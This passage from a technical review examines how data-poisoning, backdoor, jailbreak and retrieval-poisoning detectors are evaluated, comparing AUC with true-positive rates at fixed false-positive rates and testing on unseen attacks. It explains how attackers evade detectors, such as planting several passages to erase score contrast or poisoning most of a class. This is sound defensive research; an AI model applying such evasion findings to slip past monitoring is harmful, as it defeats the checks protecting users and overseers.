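Huang, Erfani and colleagues use AUC as their main measure. They prefer it to the FPR at 95% detection because a defender cleaning a dataset can't set a threshold that catches exactly 95% of the poison. In their view, it matters most that poisoned images rank above clean ones, because the defender can then delete the top few percent.

They nevertheless report the FPR at 95% TPR for three scores that measure how isolated an image is from its neighbours. When the CLIP model used a ResNet-50 image encoder, this FPR was below 1% for seven of nine attacks. It was 11–13% when the attacker put the trigger only on images whose captions already named the target, and 4–6% when several triggers had different targets. They describe these results as consistent with the AUC results. Both metrics rank the methods in broadly the same order, but the differences between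 good detectors look much larger in FPR than in AUC. The next table shows the three scores against a patch trigger when the model used a different encoder, ViT-B/16.

| Score | AUC | FPR at 95% TPR |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the 16th-nearest neighbour | 98.5% | 6.2% |
| That distance relative to the neighbours' own (SLOF) | 96.4% | 22.9% |
| The same ratio, adjusted for local dimensionality (DAO) | 95.3% | 30.3% |

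The AUCs differ by about three percentage points, but the last score flags almost five times as many clean images as the first. In a dataset of 2.3 million images, that is about 700,000 instead of 140,000.

Each measure also limits the other, so readers can check published figures for consistency. If the FPR at 95% TPR is $f$, the AUC must lie between $0.95(1-f)$ and $1-0.05f$. The paper lists an AUC of 81.9% and an FPR of 0.05% for one baseline, isolation forest, on the ViT-B/16 model, against an attack that uses no trigger and makes the model misclassify one particular image. That FPR implies an AUC of at least 94.9%, so the two figures cannot both describe the same scores.

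False alarms do little harm in this setting. Huang, Erfani and colleagues deleted the 10% of images with the highest DAO scores from the ResNet-50 training data and retrained the models. Accuracy on clean images barely changed, partly because the deleted data included junk such as placeholders for missing web images. After retraining, most attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time, though two succeeded 9.6% and 15.0% of the time.

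Their objection to a fixed TPR is sound, but it doesn't apply to a fixed FPR. A defender with clean data can choose the FPR. Without clean data, a defender can still delete a fixed share of the dataset, and when only 0.1% of the images are poisoned, deleting the most suspicious 10% gives an FPR of about 10%. The TPR at that FPR would describe their own defence more directly than AUC does.

Critics of AUC point out that it averages over all FPRs, while a detector in use has one threshold. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) make this argument in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, about attacks that predict whether an example was in a model's training data. They object that the average includes FPRs above 50%, which no one would use. One simple attack they tested had 60% accuracy on a balanced test set but a TPR of zero at an FPR of 0.1%. They recommend reporting the TPR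 at a low FPR, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, and the full curve on logarithmic axes.

Part of their argument applies only to privacy. An attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses about everyone else has an AUC of about 0.5, but it is a serious breach for the people it identifies. A poisoning detector that caught 0.1% of the poison would be worthless, because the defender needs a high TPR and a low FPR together. A low AUC is therefore more informative here than in privacy research. A high AUC doesn't guarantee a high TPR at a low FPR, but a low AUC limits the TPR, which can't exceed $\text{AUC}/(1-f)$ at an FPR of $f$. For example, a detector with an AUC of 0.6 catches at most 61% of the poison at an FPR of 1%.

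The clearest evidence that this matters in practice comes from detectors of jailbreak prompts, which are written to make a language model produce content it would normally refuse. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested four detectors that read a model's internal signals, using twelve families of attack on four language models. They set each threshold on harmless prompts from real users, aiming for an FPR of 5%, and measured the TPR separately for each family. The table gives some results for one detector, MTK.

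| Language model | Attack family | AUC | TPR at the 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | AutoDAN | 0.969 | 93.6% |
| Llama-2 | SAA | 0.942 | 11.4% |
| Llama-2 | DrAttack | 0.922 | 58.4% |
| Llama-3 | SAA | 0.918 | 0.2% |
| Mistral | SAA | 0.981 | 100% |
| Mistral | AutoDAN | 0.925 | 10.8% |

On Llama-2, the detector had a higher AUC for SAA than for DrAttack, but its TPR for SAA was only a fifth as high. The equal-variance calculation predicts a TPR of about 73% for SAA at the measured FPR of 5.4%. The actual TPR was much lower because most SAA prompts had similar scores, just below the threshold. Of the 16 combinations of detector and language model, 11 had at least one attack family of 50 or more prompts with an AUC of at least 0.85 and a TPR below 20%. At a target FPR of 1%, none of the four detectors had an average TPR above 41.6% across the families, although average AUCs were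 as high as 0.962.

AUC can also mislead about poisoned training data. On the dog-to-cat attack, *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* compared its score, which is based on recomputed class averages, with Confident Learning, which finds label errors from a classifier's predicted probabilities. Confident Learning had a higher AUC (0.959 against 0.951) but a much lower area under the precision–recall curve (0.353 against 0.727). When each method deleted 2,728 images, the attack still succeeded 67.3% of the time with Confident Learning and 25.7% with the class-average score. The deletions reached only the top 5.5% of the ranking, and most of the AUC comes from the order of the images below that.

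The area under the precision–recall curve is also an imperfect guide. In the same study, a variant of the neighbour score did better on both measures, but the attack succeeded slightly more often (56.9% instead of 53.6%), though a gap that small could be due to chance in training. Tamang describes a more basic problem with relying on AUC. When the clustering part of the combined detector flagged nothing, the combined score still had an AUC, which came entirely from the other part. Tamang warns that reporting only this AUC would misrepresent the protection the system gave.

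*Statistics Notes*, a guide for medical researchers, first uses AUC to check that a test can discriminate at all, then chooses a cut-off. The same order suits poisoning detectors. AUC is a reasonable way to discard weak scores early, before anyone has decided how many false alarms to accept. A paper that recommends a detector for use should report the TPR at a stated FPR as its main result.

### How uncertain are these numbers?

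A measured AUC would change if the researchers drew a new test set. Hanley and McNeil estimate its standard error as

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_p-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_c-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_p\,n_c}} ,$$

where $Q_1$ is the chance that two random poisoned cases both outscore one random clean case, and $Q_2$ is the chance that one poisoned case outscores two clean ones. The usual approximations are $Q_1 = A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2 = 2A^2/(1+A)$, so the formula needs only the AUC and the two sample sizes.

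In the example, with five poisoned and ten clean cases, the standard error is 0.10. A 95% interval of 1.96 standard errors on each side runs from 0.70 to above 1. An AUC can't exceed 1, so the sample is too small for this method. With 500 cases of each kind and an AUC of 0.95, the interval is 0.936–0.964. With 50 poisoned and 5,000 clean cases, it widens to 0.908–0.992, although the number of pairs is the same. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* compared the formula with DeLong's method, which uses the actual scores, on 40 datasets. The results agreed closely except on two datasets, which had only 8 and 16 positive cases.

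The TPR at a low FPR is much less certain because it can depend on two small samples, one of which is the set of poisoned cases. *Multi-scale convolution with efficient channel attention improves benign–malignant classification of spinal tumors* gives the example of a test that catches 11 of 12 malignant cases. Its TPR is 91.7%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of 61.5% to 99.8%.

The other small sample is the handful of clean cases that determine the threshold. With 1,000 clean test cases, an FPR of 0.1% means one false alarm, so the second-highest clean score sets the threshold. In 95% of repeated tests, the true FPR of such a threshold would lie between 0.02% and 0.56%. For the normal distributions with an AUC of 0.95, the TPR at an FPR of exactly 0.1% is 22%, but a test with 1,000 clean cases could give anything from about 12% to 42%, however many poisoned cases it included. With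 10,000 clean cases, the range narrows to 17–28%. With 500, the lowest measurable FPR above zero is 0.2%.

The SAA result on Llama-2 shows how much a few clean prompts can matter. Tehabsim and colleagues measured the FPR on 500 harmless prompts. As the FPR rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, a difference of 11 prompts, the TPR rose from 11.4% to 100%. A slightly different sample of clean prompts could have moved the threshold enough to turn a near-total failure into a perfect result. Tehabsim and colleagues distinguish this case from SAA on Llama-3, where the detector's failure was stable.

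An interval for the TPR has to include both sources of uncertainty. Exact binomial intervals cover only the first. *Standardization of ELISA protocols for serosurveys of the SARS-CoV-2 pandemic*, a paper on antibody tests, notes that these intervals are accurate only if the threshold comes from separate data. When researchers read the TPR from the test curve at a chosen FPR, they can use the bootstrap instead. Robin and colleagues resample the positive and negative cases separately, rebuild the curve each time and record the TPR at that FPR. In their example of predicting outcomes for 141 patients with brain haemorrhages, the 95% interval for the TPR at 10% FPR runs from 32.8% to 68.8%. At very low FPRs even the bootstrap is unreliable, because resampling can't produce a clean score higher than the highest one in the test set.

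Comparing two detectors on the same cases requires a confidence interval for the difference between their AUCs. An unusually difficult test set lowers both AUCs, so much of the uncertainty cancels out in the difference. Two AUCs can therefore differ by more than chance would explain even when their separate intervals overlap.

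## Why can a threshold that is right for clean data miss an attack?

A threshold set on clean data controls how many clean cases a detector flags. The number of poisoned cases it flags depends on their scores, and clean data contain no information about those scores. In one experiment, a detector's scores separated poisoned digits from clean ones almost perfectly, yet the detector flagged none of the poisoned digits at its chosen threshold. Some newer methods limit missed attacks, but each relies on assumptions about the attack.

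### The missing guarantee

Xian and colleagues treat detection as a test of whether an input comes from the clean distribution. They would prefer the alternative hypothesis to be that the input comes from the backdoor distribution, but the defender does not know that distribution. The clean hypothesis is specific enough for their theorem to limit the false positive rate (FPR), but the alternative, that the input does not come from the clean distribution, is compatible with any scores and so implies nothing about the true positive rate (TPR).

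Suppose clean scores follow a standard normal distribution, and the defender sets the threshold at 1.645, which gives an FPR of 5%. The table shows four attacks this defender might face.

| Scores of the poisoned cases | TPR at the threshold | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 3, standard deviation 1 | 91% | 0.98 |
| Mean 1.5, standard deviation 0.05 | 0.2% | 0.93 |
| Same distribution as the clean scores | 5% | 0.50 |
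| Mean −3, standard deviation 1 | almost 0% | 0.02 |

The clean data, the threshold and the FPR are the same in every row. More clean data would help the defender place the threshold more precisely, but would not help determine which row applies.

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove more generally, in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, that no detector can work against every possible backdoor without using information about the attacker, unless the data can take only a very small number of different values. They conclude that any detector that works must rely on an assumption about the attacker, stated or not. Detectors can still succeed against particular attacks, and they note that many published ones do.

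Xian and colleagues also work out what a defender could achieve with strong assumptions. Suppose clean inputs are normally distributed with covariance $\Sigma$, the model is a linear classifier, and the trigger adds the same vector $\gamma$ to every input. The defender knows the length of $\gamma$ but not its direction. If the attacker chose the most effective trigger of that length, only one trigger fits the backdoored model, so the defender can calculate it. The best possible score then compares how likely an input is with and without the trigger. With this score, the TPR at an FPR of $\alpha$ is

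$$\Phi(m - z_\alpha), \qquad m = \sqrt{\gamma^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\gamma},$$

where $m$ is the size of the trigger relative to the natural variation in the data. At an FPR of 1%, the TPR is 95% for $m = 4$ but only 9% for $m = 1$. Even a defender who knows the trigger exactly will miss most attacks if the trigger is small enough.

The practical detector cannot use this score, because real triggers and data do not meet the assumptions. It instead uses the distance from the clean average described earlier, which does not use the trigger's direction. On traffic signs, its AUC ranged from 0.71 to 0.99 across ten attacks, even though the FPR guarantee is the same for all of them.

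### A threshold on cluster size

Guo and colleagues tested how well thresholds set on clean data work against attacks of different sizes. They stamped a 3×3-pixel pattern on images of MNIST digits, relabelled the images as the target digit and added them to that class. Poisoned images made up between 2.5% and 55% of the class, and the tests covered each of the ten digits as the target. For each of five detectors, they chose the threshold that brought the average FPR on benign validation data closest to 5%.

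One of the five was activation clustering, which Tamang's detector also uses. Here it splits each class in two with the k-means algorithm and flags the smaller group if its share of the class is below the threshold. Clean classes tend to split roughly in half. The results below are averages over the target classes.

| Poisoned share of the target class | TPR | FPR in that class | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
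| 2.5% | 0% | 0% | 0.563 |
| 9.6% | 39.5% | 0% | 0.757 |
| 25.8% | 99.3% | 0% | 0.997 |
| 35.9% | 0% | 0% | 0.998 |
| 55.0% | 0% | 0% | 0.001 |

K-means separated the poisoned digits from the clean ones almost perfectly, both when poison made up 25.8% of the class and when it made up 35.9%. The detector's threshold for group size lay between these two shares, so it flagged nearly all the poison in the smaller attack and none in the larger one.

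The AUC of 0.998 is high because a threshold just above 36% would have caught the poison without flagging any clean digits in the target class. But Guo and colleagues calculated AUC only within that class. The same threshold would also apply to the nine clean classes, and it would flag the smaller group in any class that split more unevenly than 36 to 64. Guo and colleagues found no threshold for activation clustering that worked at every poisoning rate.

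When 55% of the class is poisoned, the clean digits are the smaller group. A threshold below 45% flags nothing, and a higher one flags the clean digits first. The ranking is almost perfectly backwards, so the AUC is 0.001. The class as a whole does not look suspicious either, because a clean class could easily split 45 to 55. This supports the earlier explanation of why Tamang's detector failed at the higher poisoning rate.

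The detector misses small attacks for a different reason. K-means is poor at finding groups of very unequal size, so it tends to split the class into two large groups, leaving the poison mixed with clean digits. Every digit in a group gets the same score, which also explains the intermediate results. The detector would average a TPR of 39.5% if it caught almost all the poison for four of the ten target digits and none for the other six.

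Another detector, SCAn, did more damage. It tests whether a class looks like a mixture of two populations and, if so, treats the smaller one as poisoned. When 35.9% of the class was poisoned, it caught 99.6% of the poison and flagged no clean digits. When 55% was poisoned, it still detected that the class was contaminated, but it flagged all the clean digits and only 0.2% of the poisoned ones. A defender who deleted the flagged examples would be left with a target class of about 7,300 poisoned digits and no clean ones.

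That result also shows that poison can raise the FPR above its target. The threshold was set for an FPR of 5%, but the FPR in the attacked class was 100%. SCAn scores an example by comparing it with the rest of its class, so adding poison also changes the scores of the clean examples, and those examples are no longer exchangeable with the calibration cases.

Guo and colleagues' own detector, CCA-UD, avoids using size as evidence. It divides each class into as many dense groups as it finds, then tests what each group does to the model:

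1. It averages the internal representations of the group's members and subtracts the average for trusted clean examples of the same class. If the group is poisoned, the difference should consist largely of the trigger's effect.
2. It adds this difference to the representations of clean examples from all the other classes.
3. It flags the group if the model now assigns a large enough share of those examples to the group's class.

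A group of images carrying the trigger should make the model classify other digits as sevens, whatever the group's size, while a group of unusual but clean sevens should not. CCA-UD caught 90.8% of the poisoned samples when they made up 2.5% of the class, and at least 98.9% at every higher rate, with a false positive rate of about 5% throughout. Beatrix, a detector that looks for unusual correlations between internal features, did almost as well against this attack.

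CCA-UD still assumes that poisoned examples form their own group and that the trigger has a similar effect when added to the representation of any clean example. Attackers who want a backdoor that works on every input have to meet something like the second condition, so it is harder to evade than a limit on group size. When Guo and colleagues replaced the small pattern with a gradual change in brightness across the image, CCA-UD caught 87.1% of the poisoned examples at the lowest poisoning rate tested, 3.5%.

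A detector called Cluster Impurity had a TPR of zero against the brightness trigger at every poisoning rate. It blurs each image and checks whether the model's prediction changes, on the assumption that blurring removes the trigger. But blurring barely affects a gradual change in brightness.

### When poison fills the context

Dahal and Xiong tested an even simpler change to the attack, in which the attacker planted more passages. The system retrieved five passages for each question, and the detectors kept the thresholds described earlier, set on clean queries for a nominal FPR of 1%.

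The two best of the six detectors look for contrast among the passages' retrieval scores, which measure how well each passage matches the question. One of the two is the score-gap detector. The table compares its HotpotQA result, given earlier, with its results for a second question set and a second answering model. Each entry is the number of successful attacks the detector stopped.

| Question set | Answering model | One planted passage | Five planted passages |
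|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Llama-3-8B | 59 of 60 | 0 of 96 |
| HotpotQA | Mistral-7B | 78 of 80 | 0 of 100 |
| Natural Questions | Llama-3-8B | 32 of 64 | 1 of 92 |
| Natural Questions | Mistral-7B | 38 of 72 | 1 of 98 |

An invented example shows why contrast disappears. Suppose the five best clean passages for a question have scores from 1.00 to 1.20, a range of 0.20. An attacker writes a passage for that question, and it scores 1.80. It pushes out the weakest clean passage, and the range grows to about 0.75. If the attacker instead plants five such passages, with scores from 1.70 to 1.80, they push out all the clean ones and the range falls to 0.10, so the scores are more uniform than in a clean context. In the HotpotQA test with five planted passages per question, every retrieved context consisted entirely of planted passages.

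Planting five passages instead of one is little extra work for the attacker, since the HotpotQA collection contains 5.2 million. In all 96 successful attacks with five passages, at least one passage was enough on its own to produce the attacker's target answer, and the other four mainly helped to hide the attack.

The Mistral results add little evidence about the detector, because it examines the retrieved passages before any model answers. Those passages were the same for both models, so changing the model changed only which attacks counted as successful. A more useful check was to recalculate the retrieval scores in two other ways, to see whether differences in passage length or scale had caused the result. With one planted passage, the detector stopped 65 of 66 attacks under one scoring method and 61 of 63 under the other, but with five it again stopped none.

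The counts overstate how often the attacks succeeded, because an answer counts if it contains the attacker's target, even if it rejects that target. On HotpotQA with Llama, a second language model judged that 35 of 100 answers endorsed the target when one passage was planted, and 77 when five were. But the failure also appears in the AUC, which fell from 0.999 to 0.46 for both contrast detectors.

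### Which failures can a new threshold repair?

A threshold is misplaced if the scores separate poisoned cases from clean ones but the threshold lies on the wrong side of the poisoned cases. Moving it fixes the failure, sometimes with few extra false positives. For the second attack in the normal-distribution example, lowering the threshold from 1.645 to 1.4 raises the FPR from 5% to 8% and the TPR from 0.2% to 98%. Activation clustering also had a misplaced threshold when 35.9% of the class was poisoned, but moving that threshold risks flagging large parts of clean classes. It is hard for the defender to know that a threshold needs to move, because the clean scores look the same whether or not it is in the right place.

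If poisoned and clean scores overlap almost completely, moving the threshold only trades missed attacks for false positives, or the reverse. This was the problem when the attacker planted five passages. Even at a nominal FPR of 20%, none of Dahal and Xiong's detectors stopped more than 4 of the 96 attacks on HotpotQA, whereas flagging a random 20% of contexts would have stopped about 19. The defender needs a different score, such as one that compares retrieved passages with something outside the retrieved set.

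When the ordering is reversed, poisoned cases score lower than clean ones, so lowering the threshold flags clean cases first. Dahal and Xiong's detector based on the lowest retrieval score in the context had an AUC of 0.000 with five planted passages. The planted passages all matched the question so well that even the worst match looked less suspicious than the passages in clean contexts. Reversing the score's sign would have produced an almost perfect detector for this attack, but they decided against it because choosing the sign after seeing the attack would tune the detector to that attack.

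A defender can, however, allow for both directions in advance by flagging scores that are unusually high or unusually low. If each of the two thresholds flags 0.5% of clean cases, the total FPR is still 1%. An AUC that rounds to 0.000 implies that the second threshold would have caught at least 90% of the fully planted contexts. But the threshold in each direction is stricter than under a one-sided rule, so it may miss attacks that the one-sided rule would catch, and placing both thresholds accurately requires more clean data.

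Whether high or low scores indicate poisoning can also vary between attacks on the same dataset. In Xian and colleagues' traffic-sign tests, a detector based on ordinary distance between internal representations had an AUC of 0.97 against a visible patch and 0.22 against an invisible trigger that differs from image to image. A two-sided rule, which flags both unusually high and unusually low scores, does not fix every reversal. For example, it would not help activation clustering when 55% of the class is poisoned, because groups of 45% and 55% are not unusual in size.

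### SAFER: learning from unlabelled inputs

A defender with no known examples of an attack may still have a batch of inputs that contains some. *SAFER* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much of such a batch is poisoned and which inputs are most likely to be clean. It can use any existing detection score.

1. Score a clean calibration set and the unlabelled batch.
2. Give each input in the batch a p-value, which is low if few clean cases look as suspicious. The p-values of clean inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about a tenth of them are above 0.9. If no poisoned input has a p-value that high, ten times the number above 0.9 estimates the number of clean inputs. For example, if 80 of 1,000 inputs are above 0.9, about 800 are clean and the poisoning rate $\pi$ is about 20%.
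3. Estimate how common each score $w$ is among the calibration cases, $\rho_c(w)$, and in the batch, $\rho_{\text{mix}}(w)$. The probability that an input with score $w$ is clean is then

$$L(w) = \frac{(1-\pi)\,\rho_c(w)}{\rho_{\text{mix}}(w)} .$$

4. Sort the inputs from most to least likely to be clean, and accept as many as possible while the average of $1 - L$ among the accepted inputs is at most a chosen limit $\alpha$.

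Suppose five inputs have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95, 0.80 and 0.40 of being clean. Accepting the first four gives an expected poisoned share of 7%, and accepting all five gives 17.6%. If the limit on this share is 10%, the method accepts the first four.

Hu and colleagues call the quantity they control the false acceptance rate, and their text describes it as the proportion of backdoored inputs that the detector mistakes for clean. That would be the ordinary miss rate, 1 − TPR. Their formula instead gives the poisoned share of the accepted inputs, which statisticians call the false omission rate:

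$$\frac{\pi\,(1-\text{TPR})}{\pi\,(1-\text{TPR}) + (1-\pi)(1-\text{FPR})} .$$

A limit on the share of accepted inputs that are poisoned can still allow a high miss rate, which is the share of poisoned inputs that are accepted. If 20% of inputs are poisoned and there are no false alarms, a 10% limit allows 44% of the poisoned inputs through. If fewer than 10% are poisoned, accepting every input meets the limit. When one input in a thousand is poisoned, the limit would have to be about 0.005% to keep the miss rate at 5%. The lowest limit Hu and colleagues tested was 1%, and their batches were 20–60% poisoned.

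Within that range, the method works considerably better than a threshold set with clean data. Hu and colleagues compared it with Xian and colleagues' detector, using the same distance-based score for both. The next table shows results for a BERT language model that sorts news articles by topic, with 20% of the inputs poisoned and a limit of 10%. The approximate TPR and FPR are calculated from the published averages.

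| Trigger | FPR, clean-data threshold | TPR, clean-data threshold | FPR, SAFER | TPR, SAFER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 5% | 0% | 12% | 70% |
| Whole sentence | 5% | 0% | 11% | 68% |
| Writing style | 5% | 3% | 9% | 63% |
| Sentence structure | 6% | 0% | 19% | 66% |

The clean-data threshold had an FPR close to 5% and caught almost none of the poison, although the same score could have been used to catch about two thirds of it. The threshold may have been too high, or the poisoned scores may have formed a narrow band with clean scores on both sides. Unlike a single threshold, SAFER can reject such a band, because it sorts inputs by their probability of being clean.

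SAFER kept the poisoned share of accepted inputs within the 10% limit in 35 of 48 cases, which covered two language models, three datasets, four triggers and two scores. The share never exceeded 11.7%. The clean-data threshold met the limit in 9 cases. When poisoned and clean scores are hard to separate, SAFER has to reject many clean inputs. In one test on hate-speech detection, it accepted only 55.5% of the clean texts, and the poisoned share was still above the limit, at 10.8%.

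The theorem behind the method is asymptotic. It limits the poisoned share to $\alpha$ plus an error that depends on unknown constants and shrinks as the calibration set and the batch grow. Even if the score distributions are quite smooth, the error shrinks roughly with the fourth root of the sample size, so reducing it tenfold could take about 10,000 times as much data. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they know less about how the method behaves with limited data.

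The theorem also requires that no poisoned input has a p-value above the cut-off in the second step. With a cut-off of 0.9, every poisoned input must look less ordinary than the most ordinary tenth of clean inputs. This is an assumption about the attack, and Pichler and colleagues' result shows that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. If poisoned inputs had the same distribution of scores as clean ones, a batch of 1,000 inputs with 200 poisoned would still have about 100 p-values above 0.9, as a clean batch would. The method would therefore estimate that the whole batch was clean and accept it all, even though 20% of it was poisoned, twice the limit.

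### A guarantee for attacks that work

An attacker usually wants the backdoor to change the model's answers, and a detector can look for that change. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) assumes the defender has a trusted clean dataset and a second version that an attacker may have altered. The defender trains a model on each.

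For any input, the test calculates a conformal p-value for every possible label under each model. A low p-value means the label fits the input unusually badly compared with other examples. Labels with p-values above a level $\epsilon$ are plausible, and the test flags the input if the two models share no plausible label. If a trigger makes the poisoned model classify a military jet as an airliner, for instance, "jet" may be the only plausible label under the clean model and "airliner" the only one under the poisoned model.

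The guarantee against misses has several conditions:

- The task has a finite set of labels, and the clean examples are exchangeable.
- The attacker alters existing training examples, by a fixed or random rule, and does not add new ones.
- Under the clean model, the attacker's label has a p-value below some level $r$ and below that of the true label.
- Under the poisoned model, the attacker's label has a p-value above $r$, and no other label does.

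Esfandiari and colleagues call an attack effective on an input if it meets the last two conditions. At $\epsilon = r$, the test always flags such an input, because the attacker's label is the only plausible one under the poisoned model and is not plausible under the clean model. The proof is short because most of this conclusion is already part of the definition of an effective attack.

For the test to be useful, such disagreements must also be rare without an attack. Esfandiari and colleagues put their probability at no more than $1-(1-\epsilon)^2$, or 9.75% at $\epsilon = 5\%$. Their proof requires two sequences of examples to be independent, which is impossible because both end with the same randomly drawn test example. A simpler argument gives nearly the same limit. If both datasets are clean and exchangeable with the new example, the example's true label is implausible under each model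 with probability at most $\epsilon$, so the probability that it is implausible under at least one of them is at most $2\epsilon$, or 10%.

An attack can make the model give the attacker's answer without being effective in this sense. Suppose that under the poisoned model the attacker's label has a p-value of 40% and the true label has a p-value of 10%. The model may well output the attacker's label, but at $\epsilon = 5\%$ the true label is still plausible. If the true label is also plausible under the clean model, the test does not flag the input.

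The experiments used a small patch as the trigger and tested on 500 poisoned and 500 clean images. The results below are for $\epsilon = 5\%$. At the lowest poisoning rate, about one CIFAR-10 image is poisoned in each pass through the training data, and a new image is chosen each time.

| Dataset | Training data poisoned | Attack success | Poisoned inputs missed | Clean inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
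| CIFAR-10 | 0.002% | 69.0% | 48.0% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01% | 97.6% | 6.4% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 100% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| GTSRB | 0.002% | 1.5% | 99.7% | 0.2% |
| GTSRB | 0.01% | 87.8% | 27.5% | 0.2% |
| GTSRB | 1% | 100% | 1.7% | 0.0% |

The test misses fewer triggered inputs when the attack succeeds more often, as the theory predicts. Many misses at low poisoning rates are harmless. On GTSRB at 0.002%, the test missed nearly all the triggered inputs, but the trigger hardly ever worked. Other misses are harmful. On GTSRB at 0.01%, the attack failed on about 12% of triggered inputs, and the test missed 27.5% of them. If the test images were representative, at least 15% of triggered inputs both fooled the model and escaped detection. The corresponding figure for CIFAR-10 at 0.002% is 17%.

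The test suits a defender who keeps a verified copy of a dataset and wants to check a later version, such as a downloaded update. It cannot help someone who receives only a finished model or a dataset that was never clean. Esfandiari and colleagues do not know the minimum amount of trusted data the method needs.

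## How should a detector be tested on attacks it has not seen?

An attack is unseen if nobody used it to design or train the detector or to set its threshold. A fair test holds out one attack at a time and fixes everything about the detector before testing it on that attack. It reports the result for each attack separately, because a real attacker can choose the attack that works best. In one comparison, six detectors each caught at least 23 of 24 models with the backdoor used to set their thresholds, but one of the six caught 1 of 24 models with another backdoor.

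### What "unseen" can mean

Attacks can still influence the design of a detector whose threshold is fitted only to clean data. *Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes InertiaGuard, a detector for models that reason about images. Only its decision threshold is fitted to data, namely a few dozen clean reasoning traces, so no attack can influence that threshold. But another setting determines which parts of the reasoning the detector examines, and the developers tried values from a quarter to twice the default on all four of their test backdoors. If they had changed the default as a result, those backdoors would no longer have been unseen.

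Other detectors learn from known attacks. A meta classifier, for example, trains on a collection of clean and backdoored models and learns to tell them apart. Its accuracy on backdoors similar to those in its training set is weak evidence of how well it will detect different ones.

A new attack can differ from known ones in several ways. The attacker may change only the trigger, such as by using another word, or switch to a different family of attack, such as warping the whole image instead of stamping a patch on it. They may also keep the trigger but poison fewer examples or train the model at a different learning rate. If they know how the detector works, they may design the attack to evade it. A detector can work against one of these changes and fail against another. Some retrieval detectors, for example, failed when only the number of planted passages changed, from one to five. A paper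 that reports results on "unseen attacks" should therefore state which changes it tested.

New training recipes can also cause false alarms, as they did for two clean models in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*. The published false positive rate came from a single recipe.

### Holding out one attack at a time

The leave-one-attack-out protocol works as follows.

1. Decide whether high or low scores are suspicious and fix all the detector's settings, using only clean data and the attacks that are not held out.
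2. If the detector learns from attacks, train it without the held-out one. To test a new family, leave out every variant of that family.
3. Set the threshold, preferably from clean cases alone, and freeze it.
4. Run the detector on the held-out attack and on clean cases that played no part in the earlier steps.
5. Report the ROC curve for that attack and the operating point at the frozen threshold.
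6. Repeat for every attack, and report the worst result beside the mean.

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) applies most of this protocol to the related problem of detecting prompts that trick a language model into revealing its hidden instructions. The developers trained the detector, AdvGuard, on three families of attack and used the fourth only in the final test. They split the benign prompts into training, validation and test sets. Each test had about 2,000 cases, half of them attacks.

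| Held-out family | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| LeakAgent | 100% | 0% |
| PLeak | 99.9% | 0% |
| PromptFuzz | 100% | 0% |
| Zhang et al. | 100% | 0% |

The table shows that the detector caught attacks from every family. It raised no false alarms on about 1,000 benign prompts, but the true FPR could still be as high as 0.3%. The nearly perfect results may also mean that the four families have a lot in common, which would make holding one out an easy test.

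An average can hide an attack that the detector misses completely. Suppose we test two detectors, A and B, on five held-out attacks. B's true positive rates (TPRs) come from the earlier equal-variance normal calculation.

| Attack | Detector A, AUC | Detector A, TPR at 1% FPR | Detector B, AUC | Detector B, TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4, each | 1.00 | 100% | 0.90 | 30% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 1% | 0.90 | 30% |
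| Mean | 0.90 | 80% | 0.90 | 30% |

The mean AUC is the same, but an attacker who knows about attack 5 can get past detector A 99% of the time. Combining all the poisoned cases into one ROC curve would not reveal this either, because the combined AUC equals the mean of the separate AUCs when each attack contributes the same number of cases and the clean cases are the same. The means describe performance against an attacker who picks one of the five attacks at random.

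*Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result on CIFAR-10. FreqDetector, which looks for traces of a trigger in an image's frequencies, had a mean AUC of 0.888 over seven attacks. Its AUC was at least 0.886 on six of them but 0.566 on WaNet, the attack that warps images.

### Thresholds chosen with the answers

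An oracle threshold is chosen using the test cases themselves, which leaks information from the test into the detector. The resulting accuracy is the highest that any threshold on the score could give on those cases, so a defender who has to choose the threshold beforehand should expect lower accuracy.

*Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents DistScan, a method for detecting backdoors in models that find and name the objects in a picture. DistScan runs a suspect model on clean images and counts how often each class appears among its raw predictions, before the model discards duplicates. It flags the model if these frequencies differ too much from those in the training data. The main test covered three attacks, two datasets and two architectures, with 18 backdoored models for each of the 12 combinations.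 For each dataset and architecture, it used the same 18 clean models for all three attacks.

Each method's threshold was the one that maximised accuracy on the models being tested. On the COCO dataset with the YOLOv5 architecture, DistScan flagged one of the 18 clean models in the test of one attack and none in the tests of the other two. The clean models were the same in all three tests, so the threshold must have varied with the attack. A defender would have needed to know which attack to expect in order to set it.

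Wang, Zhao and colleagues also tried choosing the threshold from clean models only, which a defender could do. One such rule sets the threshold at the highest clean score, and its effect can be estimated from the main results. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the oracle threshold produced no false alarms, so this rule would have caught exactly as many backdoored models as the oracle did. In the twelfth, the AUC of 0.99 implies that two to four of the 18 backdoored models scored below the highest clean model, and the rule would have missed them.

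| Threshold for DistScan | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Oracle, as published | 97.0% |
| Highest clean score, same clean models | 96.3–96.8% (calculated) |
| Highest clean score, new clean models | about 94% (expected) |

The last row is lower because a new clean model has a one-in-19 chance of scoring higher than all 18 clean models. The oracle threshold overstates DistScan's performance only slightly, because DistScan's scores separate most backdoored models from clean ones.

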